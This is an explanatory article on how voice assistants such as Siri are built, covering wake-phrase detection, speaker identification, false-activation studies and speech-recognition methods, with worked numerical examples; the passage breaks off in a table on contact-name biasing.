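# How voice assistants such as Siri are built, and why people often do not notice the AI in everyday products

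## What a voice assistant consists of

A voice assistant is a set of computer programs that takes spoken requests and answers them or acts on them. Examples include Siri, on Apple's phones, computers and watches, Amazon's Alexa, and Google's assistants. People use them to set timers, play music, get directions and send messages, and the newest versions also answer open questions and search a user's email. Several of the programs in an assistant count as artificial intelligence in the current technical sense, because their behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted using many examples rather than from rules written by hand.

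### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone says to an iPhone, "Hey Siri, text Mum I'll be ten minutes late."

A small program constantly checks the sound from the microphone for the wake phrase "Hey Siri". When it detects a close enough match, the phone treats what follows as a request. Speech recognition turns the spoken request into text. Language understanding turns the text into an action and its details, such as sending Mum a message that says "I'll be ten minutes late". The phone's ordinary software then finds Mum's number and passes the message to the Messages app. Speech synthesis produces the voice that reads the message back or confirms that it has been sent. Each step can run on the phone or on a company's servers, and the person speaking usually cannot tell which.

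"Language understanding" is an engineer's name for a task. It implies nothing about whether the program grasps what it is to be late.

Some requests skip part of the chain. Users can start Apple's rebuilt Siri without the wake phrase by pressing the side button of an iPhone, swiping down from the top of the screen or, on the Vision Pro headset, looking at Siri and starting to speak (Apple, 2026). Typed requests skip speech recognition as well.

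If each of five stages works correctly 97 times in 100, and errors are independent, all five succeed in about 86 cases out of 100 (0.97⁵). This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a later stage can sometimes correct an earlier one. Street noise, for example, can disrupt both the detection of the wake phrase and the transcript, while a contact search may still find "Mum" when the transcript reads "text mom". But because errors can build up across stages, a good score for one stage is weak evidence of how well the whole assistant works, and reading a message back before sending it is worth the few extra seconds.

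### Models, parameters and training

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules, such as "if the battery falls below 20 per cent, show a warning". Nobody has managed to write rules that pick out the word "late" in every voice and accent, over background noise. Engineers instead choose a general-purpose formula with many adjustable numbers and have a computer set those numbers from examples. The formula with its numbers filled in is called a model, the numbers are its parameters, and setting them is called training.

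Most models in a voice assistant are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, adds the results and one further parameter together, and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing negative sums with zero. For example, a unit with inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 0.8 and −0.1, and an added parameter of 0.1 outputs 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a speech network, the first layer takes in measurements of sound, and the last might output a score for each possible letter or word.

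Now suppose the correct output for this example was 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. For each parameter, training works out how fast the error would change if that parameter rose a little, a quantity called the slope, and then moves the parameter the opposite way:

new value = old value − step size × slope

The slopes here are −0.7 and −2.8 for the two weights and −1.4 for the constant. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.87 and 0.18 and the constant becomes 0.24. The same inputs now give 1.035, and the error drops from 0.49 to about 0.001. Training a real network repeats this over a huge number of examples and millions or billions of parameters. The steps are kept small because a change that improves the answer to one example can worsen the answer to another.

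A model tends to do best on inputs that resemble its training examples, so a speech model trained on few Glaswegian speakers will probably transcribe Glaswegians worse. When a model fails, engineers cannot point to a faulty line of code, so they have to describe its quality by error rates on test recordings. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so asking Siri to text Mum does not change Siri's models unless the company collects that request, or something derived from it, and trains on it later.

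For speech recognition, the correct answers used in training have traditionally been labels that people produce by listening to recordings and typing what they hear. Text doesn't need to be labelled by hand, because a model can practise predicting the next word of a document, and the actual next word serves as the correct answer. This made it possible to train very large networks on very broad material. The result is a foundation model, which its makers then adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to drafting email. Previously, developers usually trained a separate model for each task. Apple's current foundation models, which run partly on the device and partly on servers, came out of a collaboration with Google involving its Gemini models.

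### Data, software and models

An assistant draws on three sorts of material, and everyday talk about "the AI" tends to run them together.

Data includes the recordings, labels and text used to train the models, as well as the information needed to handle a request, such as the contact list with an entry for Mum, the message thread and the calendar. Software is the conventional code around the models, including the operating system, the apps, the permission settings and the services that send a message or book a table. Models turn sound into text and text into a proposed action, but they cannot send anything by themselves, so software has to act on their output.

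The division is fairly clear in Apple's rebuilt Siri. Its models are the foundation models just mentioned, and its data is what Apple calls personal context, drawn from a user's messages, emails and photos. Software called the "system orchestrator" connects them, using the Spotlight index (the catalogue behind Apple's search function) and a component called App Toolbox. Apple says the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device.

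The distinction matters when something goes wrong. If a message reaches the wrong person, the speech model may have transcribed "Mum" as "Tom", the contact list may hold an old number, or the Messages app may have mishandled a correct instruction. The user sees the same failure in each case, but the fixes are different. The speech model needs more or better training, the contact needs editing, and the app needs its code corrected.

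### From a defence project to iOS 27

Siri began as military research. In the early 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, asked SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, to look into a "personalized assistant that learns", according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010). DARPA awarded SRI $22 million in 2003, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. SRI called its project CALO. The wider DARPA programme grew to $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*. The aim was to build assistants that could reason, learn from experience, explain their actions and cope with surprises. Carnegie Mellon University, which took part, also describes everyday tasks such as taking notes of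 meetings.

SRI spun off a company, Siri, Inc., in 2007 to bring the technology to consumers, and the company raised $24 million in two rounds, according to SRI's *Siri*. Its free app came out on 4 February 2010, at first only for the iPhone 3GS. It could reserve a restaurant table, book concert tickets or look up the weather in response to a spoken command. News broke on 28 April that Apple had bought the company. In October 2011 Apple unveiled Siri as a built-in feature of the iPhone 4S, so users no longer had to find and install it.

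Amazon followed in November 2014 with Alexa, in a screenless speaker called the Echo, and Google announced its Assistant in May 2016. In 2025 both companies began moving their users to Alexa+ and Gemini, successors that rely on large language models.

For a long time, Siri's abilities were much narrower than what CALO aimed for. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) describes using Siri for reminders, timers, music and, when driving, messages. He says its shortcomings had "trained" him not to rely on it for more. He is only one technology writer, but his habit is probably common.

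Apple released the rebuilt version, which it calls Siri AI, as a beta (a test release) with the iPhone system iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. Gizmodo reported that it worked only in English at first. iOS 27.2 added five more languages on 26 October (Blake, *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages*, 2026), and Apple has promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. The next update, iOS 27.3, was still in testing on 4 December. Gizchina expected it in mid-December and noted that the latest test version fixes a privacy bug in Siri AI (*iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big*, 2026).

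The table combines the device list that Apple published in June with the languages and limits that Blake reported in October.

| | Where the rebuilt Siri is available |
|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and all models from the iPhone 16 on |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro) and iPads with an M1 chip or later |
| Mac | Macs with an M1 chip or later, and the MacBook Neo |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby |
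| Headset | Apple Vision Pro |
| Languages | English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish |
| European Union | Mac and Vision Pro only |
| China | Not in the initial release |
| Age | 13 and over |

Daily limits also apply to requests that need Apple's server models. The name "Siri" currently covers two rather different systems. Someone with a standard iPhone 15, or with any iPhone in Paris, does not have the new one, and we can learn little about one version by testing the other.

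The gap in the EU comes from a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which obliges the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the law and complains that regulators accepted none of its proposed solutions. A European Commission spokesman, quoted in Chan's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), replied that nothing in the Act stops Apple from introducing new products and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Act allows the launch if rival assistants get equal access, and Apple maintains that the access Brussels wants would expose users' data. In October Apple said it was still looking for "a path forward", in a statement reproduced in Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026).

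### What a user can fail to notice

People can use all this every day and not notice it, but "not noticing" may mean several things.

People may not know that a product contains AI. This is unlikely with an assistant that has a name, a voice and now "AI" in its title, but much more likely with the features that Apple (2026) announced on the same day in June for its ordinary apps. When a user calls an airline, the Phone app can bring up the booking code from an old email. Safari sorts open tabs by topic, and the Home app merges a run of alerts into one. Users don't have to address an assistant to get any of these features. Someone who receives a dictated text message may also be unaware that AI was involved, because the message looks like any other. If Siri drafted the wording too, it may have copied the punctuation and tone that the sender normally uses with that person.

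A person can also have this AI awareness and still lack knowledge of operation, which means knowing what the product hears, stores and sends. For example, Apple states that the airline feature looks at whom the user is calling, not at what they say, and that it runs entirely on the phone. A user who knows that AI is involved could easily think the phone listens to the call and reports back to Apple, which would make the product seem more intrusive than Apple describes it. People can also make the opposite mistake, for instance by assuming that no employee ever listens to recordings of requests to an assistant.

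Finally, a person may understand a product but not notice when it is active. The program that checks for "Hey Siri" runs without any action by the user, and television dialogue that resembles the phrase can activate Siri by mistake while everyone is watching the screen. Automatic proofreading runs while people are focused on the sentence they are typing.

Each of these gaps needs its own test. Researchers can measure awareness by asking people whether their phone uses AI, and knowledge of how the assistant works by asking where a recording goes. To test whether people noticed the speaker switching on during a film, researchers would have to compare people's memories with the speaker's log.

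## Detecting the wake phrase

Apple introduced "Hey Siri" with the iPhone 6, where it worked only while the phone was charging. From the iPhone 6S on, a small low-power processor has checked the microphone's signal, so the feature works at any time, as Apple explains in an article on recognising the owner's voice. That processor's program must pick out two words from a day of sound without draining the battery. Apple has published the original design in enough detail to follow it by hand.

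### From sound to a score

The microphone delivers 16,000 readings of the sound wave per second, according to Apple. Software groups them into frames of about 0.01 seconds (160 readings each) and calculates each frame's spectrum, the amount of energy at each pitch. A neural network takes in about twenty frames, or 0.2 seconds of sound, and outputs a probability for each of about 20 sound classes. It repeats this for every new frame, roughly a hundred times a second.

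Most of the classes represent pieces of the phrase. Apple splits each speech sound in "Hey Siri" into a beginning, a middle and an end, and takes the neighbouring sounds into account, so one class might be the first part of an "s" between two particular vowels. The remaining classes cover silence and all other speech.

When Apple first trained the network, nobody had used "Hey Siri" hands-free, but some users had been saying it after pressing the button. Apple used those recordings together with general speech. Siri's main speech recogniser labelled every frame with a sound class, and staff checked some of the transcripts. The engineers allowed for two American pronunciations of "Siri", with the first vowel as in "serious" or as in "Syria".

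The right sounds also have to come in the right order. The detector therefore keeps a running score for each position in the phrase, called a state, and updates all the scores at every frame:

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here F(i, t) is the highest total among all ways of matching the sound so far to the phrase and ending in state i at frame t. The speaker was either already in state i one frame ago or has moved on from the previous state, and the formula keeps whichever gives the higher total. The terms for staying, s(i), and for moving on, m(i−1), come from how long each sound lasted in the training data. The last term, q(i, t), is the logarithm of the network's probability for that state's sound. On this scale a probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about −0.1, and 0.02 becomes about −4.

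Suppose a phrase has three states, S, I and R. Staying in a state lowers the score by 0.5 (s = −0.5), moving to the next state lowers it by 1 (m = −1), and a match must begin with S at frame 1. A speaker holds the S for two frames and then says I and R.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q for S | −0.1 | −0.2 | −4 | −4 |
| q for I | −4 | −2 | −0.2 | −4 |
| q for R | −4 | −4 | −2 | −0.1 |
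| F for S | −0.1 | −0.8 | −5.3 | −9.8 |
| F for I | none | −3.1 | −2.0 | −6.5 |
| F for R | none | none | −6.1 | −3.1 |

The detector can reach I at frame 3 in two ways. Staying in I would give −0.5 − 3.1 = −3.6, while moving on from S gives −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. The detector keeps the higher score, −1.8, and adds the network's −0.2 to get −2.0. At frame 4, moving on to R gives −1 − 2.0 − 0.1 = −3.1, which is the score for the whole phrase. If the same four frames arrive in reverse order, the final score is −12.7. A threshold of −4 would therefore accept the phrase and reject its reversal, although both contain the same sounds.

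The real detector has more states and can begin a match at any frame. It also counts the frames in each match, presumably so that people who speak slowly don't get worse scores just because their matches span more frames.

### A small network and a larger one

The iPhone runs this procedure with two networks. The first version of the network for the low-power processor had five hidden layers (those between the input and the output) of 32 units each, while the one on the main processor had five of 192. Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, so the small network had 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 weights between its hidden layers and the larger one had 4 × 192 × 192 = 147,456, or 36 times as many. Both also had weights leading in from the frames and out to the sound classes.

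Only the small network runs all the time. When its score passes a threshold, the low-power processor wakes the main processor, which scores the sound again with the larger network. It makes sense to set the small network's threshold low and leave most of the rejecting to the larger one. A false alarm from the small network only uses a moment of computing that the user never sees, but if it misses a "Hey Siri", the larger network never gets the sound and can't correct the mistake.

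The Apple Watch has less power to spare, so Apple gave it a single network of intermediate size. The network ran only after the wearer raised a wrist, and it could use about 5 per cent of the watch's limited computing budget. Because people often start speaking while the wrist is still moving, Apple also had to allow for recordings that missed the start of the phrase.

In this original design, sound that passed every test on the phone went to Apple's servers, where the main speech recogniser checked the opening words again. If it transcribed them as "Hey Seriously", for example, the server sent the phone a signal to cancel, although the sound had already left the phone.

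### The system since iOS 17

iOS 17, released in 2023, added "Siri" on its own as a wake phrase alongside "Hey Siri". The shorter phrase is harder to detect because it contains less sound to match, and because people also say the name when talking about the assistant. Apple describes a longer series of checks for the shorter phrase, all of which run on the device if the hardware is recent enough.

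The first stage is still a small network combined with the scoring procedure above. It has 23 states: three for each of seven speech sounds, one for silence and one for background. To save memory, Apple compresses each weight to 4 bits, so it can take only 16 values. The phone keeps the latest sound in a small store that it continually overwrites, and it discards any sound in which the detector finds no sign of the phrase.

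The main processor then checks possible matches with a conformer, a type of neural network that combines convolution, which picks up patterns among neighbouring frames, with self-attention, which can link any frame to any other. This network processes the whole stretch of sound at once. Its training drew on an idea that Sigtia, Clark and colleagues tested at Apple in *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*. Because recordings of a particular wake phrase are scarce, they first trained a model to transcribe speech sounds from a large general collection. They then trained it simultaneously on that task and on telling real wake phrases from a much smaller set of confusing examples. This halved errors in a range of difficult conditions without adding parameters.

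#### Recognising the owner's voice

A personal device such as an iPhone next checks whether the speaker is the owner. False activations can occur when the owner says something similar ("seriously"), when someone else says "Hey Siri", or when someone else says something similar ("cereal"). Speaker identification mainly helps with the last two cases.

During set-up, the owner reads out five phrases, such as "Siri, play some music" and "Hey Siri, get directions home". A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers called a speaker vector. In the version that Apple explains most fully, engineers trained this network to tell 16,000 users apart, using about 150 recordings from each. They then removed the output layer, which identified the user, and kept the 100 numbers that fed into it. These numbers also help distinguish voices that were not in the training data.

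To compare two vectors, the phone multiplies them number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. This cosine score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The phone averages the new recording's scores against all the stored vectors and continues only if the average exceeds a threshold.

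People usually set up a phone somewhere quiet, so the five original recordings contain little car or street noise. In Apple's design, the phone therefore added the vector of each accepted request until the profile held 40 vectors. If the phone accepts other people's requests early on, their voices become part of the profile and the phone may begin to reject its owner. The phone also kept the "Hey Siri" recordings so that it could rebuild the profile when an update installed a new network.

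#### Three checks on the whole request

These stages can still accept sound by mistake, so Apple's later system also uses three methods to examine what follows the wake phrase.

One check uses the speech recogniser's uncertainty. Before choosing a transcript, a recogniser keeps a network of competing word sequences, called a lattice. A clear request such as "Siri, what time is it?" leaves few competitors, while background chatter leaves many. The check uses the whole lattice because the recogniser's best guess sometimes includes a wake phrase that nobody said. An early version cut false activations by 87 per cent and still responded to 99 per cent of deliberate ones, according to *Apple researchers are improving voice wake word detection and speaker identification* (2020).

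Another check ignores the words and uses only the sound, including the speaker's intonation and the level of background noise, to estimate whether someone is addressing the device. It doesn't depend on the recogniser, so it doesn't repeat the recogniser's mistakes. The last check uses only the transcript. It is meant to catch sentences like "I asked Siri yesterday", in which the speaker said the name but was not calling the assistant.

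Apple calls the complete system highly accurate, but its article gives no error rates. Apple researchers have since tried to merge the stages. *SELMA* (2025) presents a single language model that takes in speech, detects the wake phrase, determines whether the speech is meant for the device, and transcribes it. The model did better than systems built for each task separately.

Researchers have also worked on follow-up requests, for which users don't repeat the wake phrase. A model has to classify from the speech alone whether "and tomorrow?" is meant for the assistant or for someone at the table. Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024), in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, gave the model the earlier request as well as the follow-up. This reduced false alarms by 20 to 40 per cent when the threshold was set so that the system rejected 10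 per cent of real follow-ups, which is still a lot of missed requests.

### Choosing a threshold

Apple measures the detector by two kinds of error. The false-accept rate is the number of false activations per hour, and the false-reject rate is the share of real attempts that fail. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so engineers need a better model to reduce both at once.

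They can, however, vary the threshold according to the situation. Apple uses a normal threshold and a lower, second-chance threshold. In the toy example these might be −4 and −6. A score of −5 would not activate Siri, but for the next few seconds the phone would accept any score above −6, because a person who gets no response will probably repeat the phrase. This adds few false activations because the phone uses the lower threshold only briefly.

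Amazon adjusted its threshold according to what the speaker was doing. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo. Its detector gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1 and normally accepted scores above 0.57, but the threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call. When a score fell between 0.1 and the threshold, the Echo logged a near miss and sent no audio to Amazon.

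#### Why rare errors are hard to count

Apple wants to be able to estimate false-activation rates as low as one per week, which takes a great deal of test audio. A detector with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of making no false activations in a week (168 hours) of audio, and would then look perfect. In 2,000 hours it would make about 12 on average, but 8 or 16 would not be surprising. To reduce the typical error in the estimate to 10 per cent, Apple would need enough audio to produce about 100 false activations, or 16,800 hours. Apple says it uses thousands of hours, including podcasts and Siri requests that do not contain the phrase, in many languages.

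Apple's comparison of three speaker-identification models shows that even that can be too little. The engineers used 2,800 hours of audio without the wake phrase, plus real attempts by 150 people to say it.

| Model for recognising the speaker | False accepts | Real attempts rejected | Other people's "Hey Siri" accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | 2 per month | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 100 units | 1 per month | 5.9% | 3.1% |
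| Neural network, four hidden layers of 256 units | 1 per month | 5.2% | 3.2% |

If a month means 720 hours of audio, 2,800 hours is just under four months. The drop from two false accepts per month to one is then from about eight in total to about four, which could easily be chance. The other two columns are better evidence that the neural networks helped. Even the best model failed to respond to its owner about once in every 19 attempts.

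After release, Apple estimates false activations every week from samples of real use. It cannot count missed attempts this way, because a phone that fails to respond doesn't capture the request. Instead, it looks at activations that only just passed the threshold, and at near misses on phones its staff carry. Users know when Siri has failed to respond, but may not notice a false activation.

Academic researchers often accept far more false alarms than Apple aims for. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), which adapts an existing speech recogniser to detect wake words without further training, allows up to 0.5 false alarms per hour when choosing a threshold, or 84 per week of continuous sound. The researchers set the threshold on 5,000 utterances without the wake word. Even at two seconds each, these would last less than three hours, so the limit allows only about one false alarm in the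 whole set. Such a test can show that one method is better than another, but it gives little indication of how often an assistant would wake by mistake over a year in someone's kitchen.

The significance of one false activation a week depends on how often someone uses the assistant and how many devices are in use. For someone who makes 35 real requests a week, one activation in 36 is false, compared with one in two for someone who makes a single request. Across 100 million devices, the same rate would produce 100 million false activations a week, or about 165 every second. This is only an illustration, as many devices are switched off or in quiet rooms, but Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. At that scale, even a rare error produces many accidental recordings, some of which have reached human reviewers and, later, the courts.

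### Outside tests around 2020

Two research groups independently tested smart speakers by playing them many hours of speech and recording when they lit up. Schönherr and colleagues put 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each speaker's indicator. Four were Amazon Echo Dots set to different wake words. The researchers played 13 sets of audio, each 24 hours long, taken from television series, American news programmes and collections of recorded speech. They played every set twice and replayed each suspicious passage ten times. They then removed cases in which someone had said the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

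| Wake word | False activations in 312 hours of audio | Hours per false activation |
|---|---|---|
| Hey Siri (HomePod) | 8 | 39 |
| OK Google, Hey Google | 16 | 20 |
| Echo | 43 | 7 |
| Amazon | 57 | 5 |
| Computer | 77 | 4 |
| Alexa | 99 | 3 |
| Cortana, Hey Cortana | 197 | 1.6 |

Most of the mistakes involved similar-sounding phrases, such as "a city" for "Hey Siri" and "a lesson" for "Alexa". Six hours of noise without speech activated nothing, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* did set off "Alexa". The researchers found no notable difference between male and female voices.

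Not every false activation led to an unwanted answer, because the companies' servers checked the wake word again. Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197 false activations, while for some other wake words about half passed. Even when Amazon's server rejected the activation, the Echo had already uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound.

The later journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), reports a published collection of more than 350 verified triggers, compared with the more than 1,000 announced in 2020. The exact counts therefore deserve less weight than the large differences between wake words.

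In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of 12 Netflix series to seven speakers, twice in Boston and twice in London. They detected activations with a camera and, for some devices, also used the companies' logs and the speakers' internet traffic. In the Boston tests, Microsoft's Cortana speaker had 54 distinct false activations, an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51.

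The rate of 0.95 false activations per hour in this experiment's summary is for one device, the Google Home Mini, during one series, *The West Wing*. Dubois and colleagues report on their project page that over all 12 series, the highest rate for any speaker was 0.40 per hour and the HomePod's was 0.38. Phrases that set off the HomePod included "I'm sorry", "hey, Charity" and "they secretly". Half of its false activations lasted at least four seconds, and a tenth lasted ten seconds or more, which is enough for a couple of sentences of private conversation. The researchers found no evidence that any of the speakers recorded constantly.

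The two experiments produced very different results for the HomePod. Schönherr's group recorded one false activation every 39 hours, while Dubois's group recorded one every 2.6 hours. Different counting methods probably explain part of the gap. Schönherr's group counted only activations that they could reproduce, whereas Dubois's group counted everything that happened at least once, and most of those events appeared in fewer than a quarter of their repetitions. Only 17.7 per cent of the HomePod's false activations, about nine, appeared in more than three quarters of the repetitions. Counting only those nine would give one every 15 hours over the 134 hours tested, which is much closer to the result from Schönherr's group. The programmes, rooms and software versions also differed.

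A false activation matters to someone living with a speaker even if it would not happen again, so the higher rate is arguably more relevant. In a household with the television on for three hours a day, the lower rate means about one false activation every two weeks, and the higher rate means about eight a week. Both are well above one per week of continuous sound, but Apple gave that figure as a rate it wanted to be able to measure, not as a promise about the HomePod. The HomePod is meant to respond to anyone in the room, so it cannot reject a voice for not being the owner's.

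These results are out of date, because the researchers tested the HomePod before "Siri" alone became a wake phrase and before Apple described its current series of checks. Those two changes have opposite effects, and there appears to be no comparable independent test of current devices showing which effect is larger.

### What newer evidence there is

People still trigger Siri by accident. *How To Make Your iPhone Respond Only To 'Hey Siri'* (Adorno, 2026) explains how to drop the shorter wake phrase and retrain the phone on one's voice. *Stop accidentally triggering Siri by changing these accessibility settings* (James, 2026) was still offering remedies on 5 December. Such guides suggest that enough people have the problem to search for help, but they don't show how often it happens.

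Researchers at Samsung call false activations "a persistent challenge". Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, studied 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant, of which human labellers judged 1,309 to be unintentional. The data set was for evaluating a detector and was not a random sample of use, so these figures do not give a false-activation rate. The study does show how hard it is to correct mistakes afterwards, even with a large language model that has the transcript, features of the sound and information about the device.

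The researchers' basic system cancelled a request when the model's confidence that the request was unintentional reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the system caught 55 per cent of the false activations but also cancelled 21 per cent of real requests made in noise or other difficult conditions. At 0.90, the figures fell to 25 and 11 per cent.

They then added a memory of past mistakes, based on how users react. If someone says "stop" or ignores the answer, the activation was probably false, and if someone repeats a request, the assistant probably missed a real one. With this memory and a threshold of 0.90, the system caught 41 per cent of the false activations and cancelled 6.5 per cent of the difficult real requests. These figures probably overstate its performance, because some of the test cases had also helped to build the memory. In a cleaner test on 180 confident mistakes from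 other sessions, the memory corrected 54 per cent.

An assistant without a wake phrase can also pick up speech not meant for it. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), Schneider, Mercier and colleagues analysed six months of use of a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. Its microphone opens when the wearer touches the screen or when the assistant starts a conversation, such as to remind them to drink. Of 3,030 different inputs that the assistant could not match to a request, 71 per cent were unintended, and many were fragments of background speech. Unmatched inputs made up 6 to 7 per cent of all requests, so probably at least one request in 25 was unintended.

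## Turning speech into text

Once the phone has accepted "Hey Siri", speech recognition has to turn the rest of the sound into the words "text Mum I'll be ten minutes late". If the speaker takes 2.4 seconds, the recogniser gets 240 frames of the kind the wake-phrase detector uses. A faster speaker might fit the same request into 180. Nothing in the frames marks where a word begins. The mouth closes briefly for the "k" sound in "text", which leaves a short silence inside the word, while "ten" runs straight into "minutes". The recogniser has to work out which words the person said and which frames belong to each word, and each answer depends on the other.

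### Separate models for sounds and words

The older design splits the job between several components. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that Apple used. An acoustic model scores how well the frames match each speech sound. In many such systems, a pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds in each word. A language model, trained on text, scores how likely a sequence of words is. "Ten minutes late" and "ten minute slate" contain the same sounds in the same order, so only the language model can reliably tell them apart.

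A typical way to combine the scores is:

total = acoustic score + w × language score − p × number of words

Both scores are logarithms of probabilities, as in the wake-phrase detector. Engineers choose w, which sets how much the language model counts, and p, which makes the recogniser less likely to insert extra short words. Suppose both phrases have an acoustic score of −20, but "ten minutes late" has a language score of −9 and the other phrase has −17. With w = 1, "ten minutes late" scores higher by 8. The same preference for likely wording makes the recogniser more likely to get unusual wording wrong, such as a rare surname.

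### Networks trained end to end

The older way of training an acoustic model requires a correct label for every frame. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) points out that better labelling of frames doesn't necessarily produce better transcripts. An end-to-end network instead learns the whole step from sound to text, using only recordings and their transcripts.

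One way to train such a network is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006. For every frame, the network assigns a probability to each letter and to a blank symbol, which means "no new letter here". Software turns a row of symbols into text by merging repeats and then deleting the blanks.

| One symbol per frame (– is the blank) | After merging repeats | Text |
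|---|---|---|
| M M – U U M | M – U M | MUM |
| – M U U – M | – M U – M | MUM |
| A N N A A – | A N A – | ANA |
| A N – N A A | A N – N A | ANNA |

The last two rows show why the blank is necessary. Without it, the software could not tell a long "n" from a double one.

Many rows give the same text. With only four frames, seven rows collapse to "MUM". Training raises the combined probability of all the rows that give the correct text, so nobody has to mark which frames belong to which letter. Adding up the rows also matters when the computer chooses the output text. Suppose there are two frames, and in each the letter I has a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The most likely single row is two blanks (0.36), which gives no text. But three rows collapse to "I", and their probabilities add up to 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. In practice the computer keeps running totals from frame to frame,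 much as the wake-phrase detector does, but it adds the alternatives together, while the detector keeps only the best one.

CTC chooses the symbol for each frame from the sound, without using the symbols it chose for other frames. It therefore lacks a language model, and adding one greatly improves the results, according to *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2015).

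The transducer, which Graves proposed in 2012, builds something like a language model into the network. One part processes the sound, and another, the prediction network, processes the text produced so far. Together they score every possible next symbol. If a letter or word piece scores highest, the system adds it to the text; if the blank does, the system moves on to the next frame. After "ten minutes l", the prediction network would raise the score of "ate" even if a bus had drowned out part of the word. Because a transducer can work through the frames in order, text can appear while the person is still speaking. Amazon researchers used a transducer with 148 million parameters, trained on 100,000 hours of requests to voice assistants, in the experiments on pauses described below.

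### Recognition by a foundation model

Apple's current Dictation feature passes speech to a foundation model that also handles text. *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (Yadla, Samragh Razlighi and colleagues, 2026) describes the audio tokenizer, a network that converts sound into vectors for the model. It takes in a frame of 80 numbers every 10 milliseconds and puts out one vector for every 80 milliseconds, so the 240 frames of the request to text Mum become 30 vectors.

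Apple supports two ways of passing these vectors to the foundation model. The tokenizer can match each vector to the closest entry in a fixed list and send that entry's position, which the model looks up as it would a piece of a word. Alternatively, a small extra layer can convert each vector directly into the form the model uses for words. This avoids rounding to the closest entry, but the layer has to be trained for that particular model. In either case, the model then produces the transcript piece by piece, using the sound and the text so far.

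A model with such broad training in text can add punctuation, leave out "um" and use the rest of a sentence to work out an unclear word. It can also produce fluent text that nobody said. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o recordings of severely impaired English speech, and its output sometimes switched into other languages. Telling it to transcribe word for word cut its errors from 60.1 to 52.9 per 100 words, mainly by reducing this switching.

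A specialised model can beat a general one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) presents an open model for text, images and sound, and reports that dedicated audio models still outperformed it on short English recordings, by wide margins on two of the test sets.

The kind of speech affects accuracy much more than most design choices do. Yadla and colleagues tested a compressed tokenizer with a small transcription network in place of the foundation model. This system got 1.9 per cent of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks, 6.1 per cent on TED talks, 11.1 per cent on speeches in the European Parliament, and about 24 per cent on both recorded meetings and companies' earnings calls. It was a research version that differs in several respects from the one on people's phones. Even so, the results show why a claim of "98 per cent accuracy" is hard to judge without knowing what kind of speech was tested.

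### Beam search and the contact list

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 8 × 10³² seven-word transcripts, far too many to score. Recognisers therefore commonly use beam search, which works through the sound from start to finish. At each step, it extends its current partial transcripts in every plausible way, scores the results and keeps only the best few.

Beam search can drop the right answer early, and this is likely to happen with names. *Fast and Robust Unsupervised Contextual Biasing for Speech Recognition* (2020) explains that names from a user's contacts are often missing from the recogniser's vocabulary and tend to get very low language scores. For example, if a user asks for Aoife, an Irish name pronounced "EE-fa", a search that keeps only two candidates may drop the name because two others score higher.

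| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language score | Total | Total with a bonus of 4 for Aoife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text Eva | −1.0 | −6.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| text Ava | −1.8 | −6.0 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
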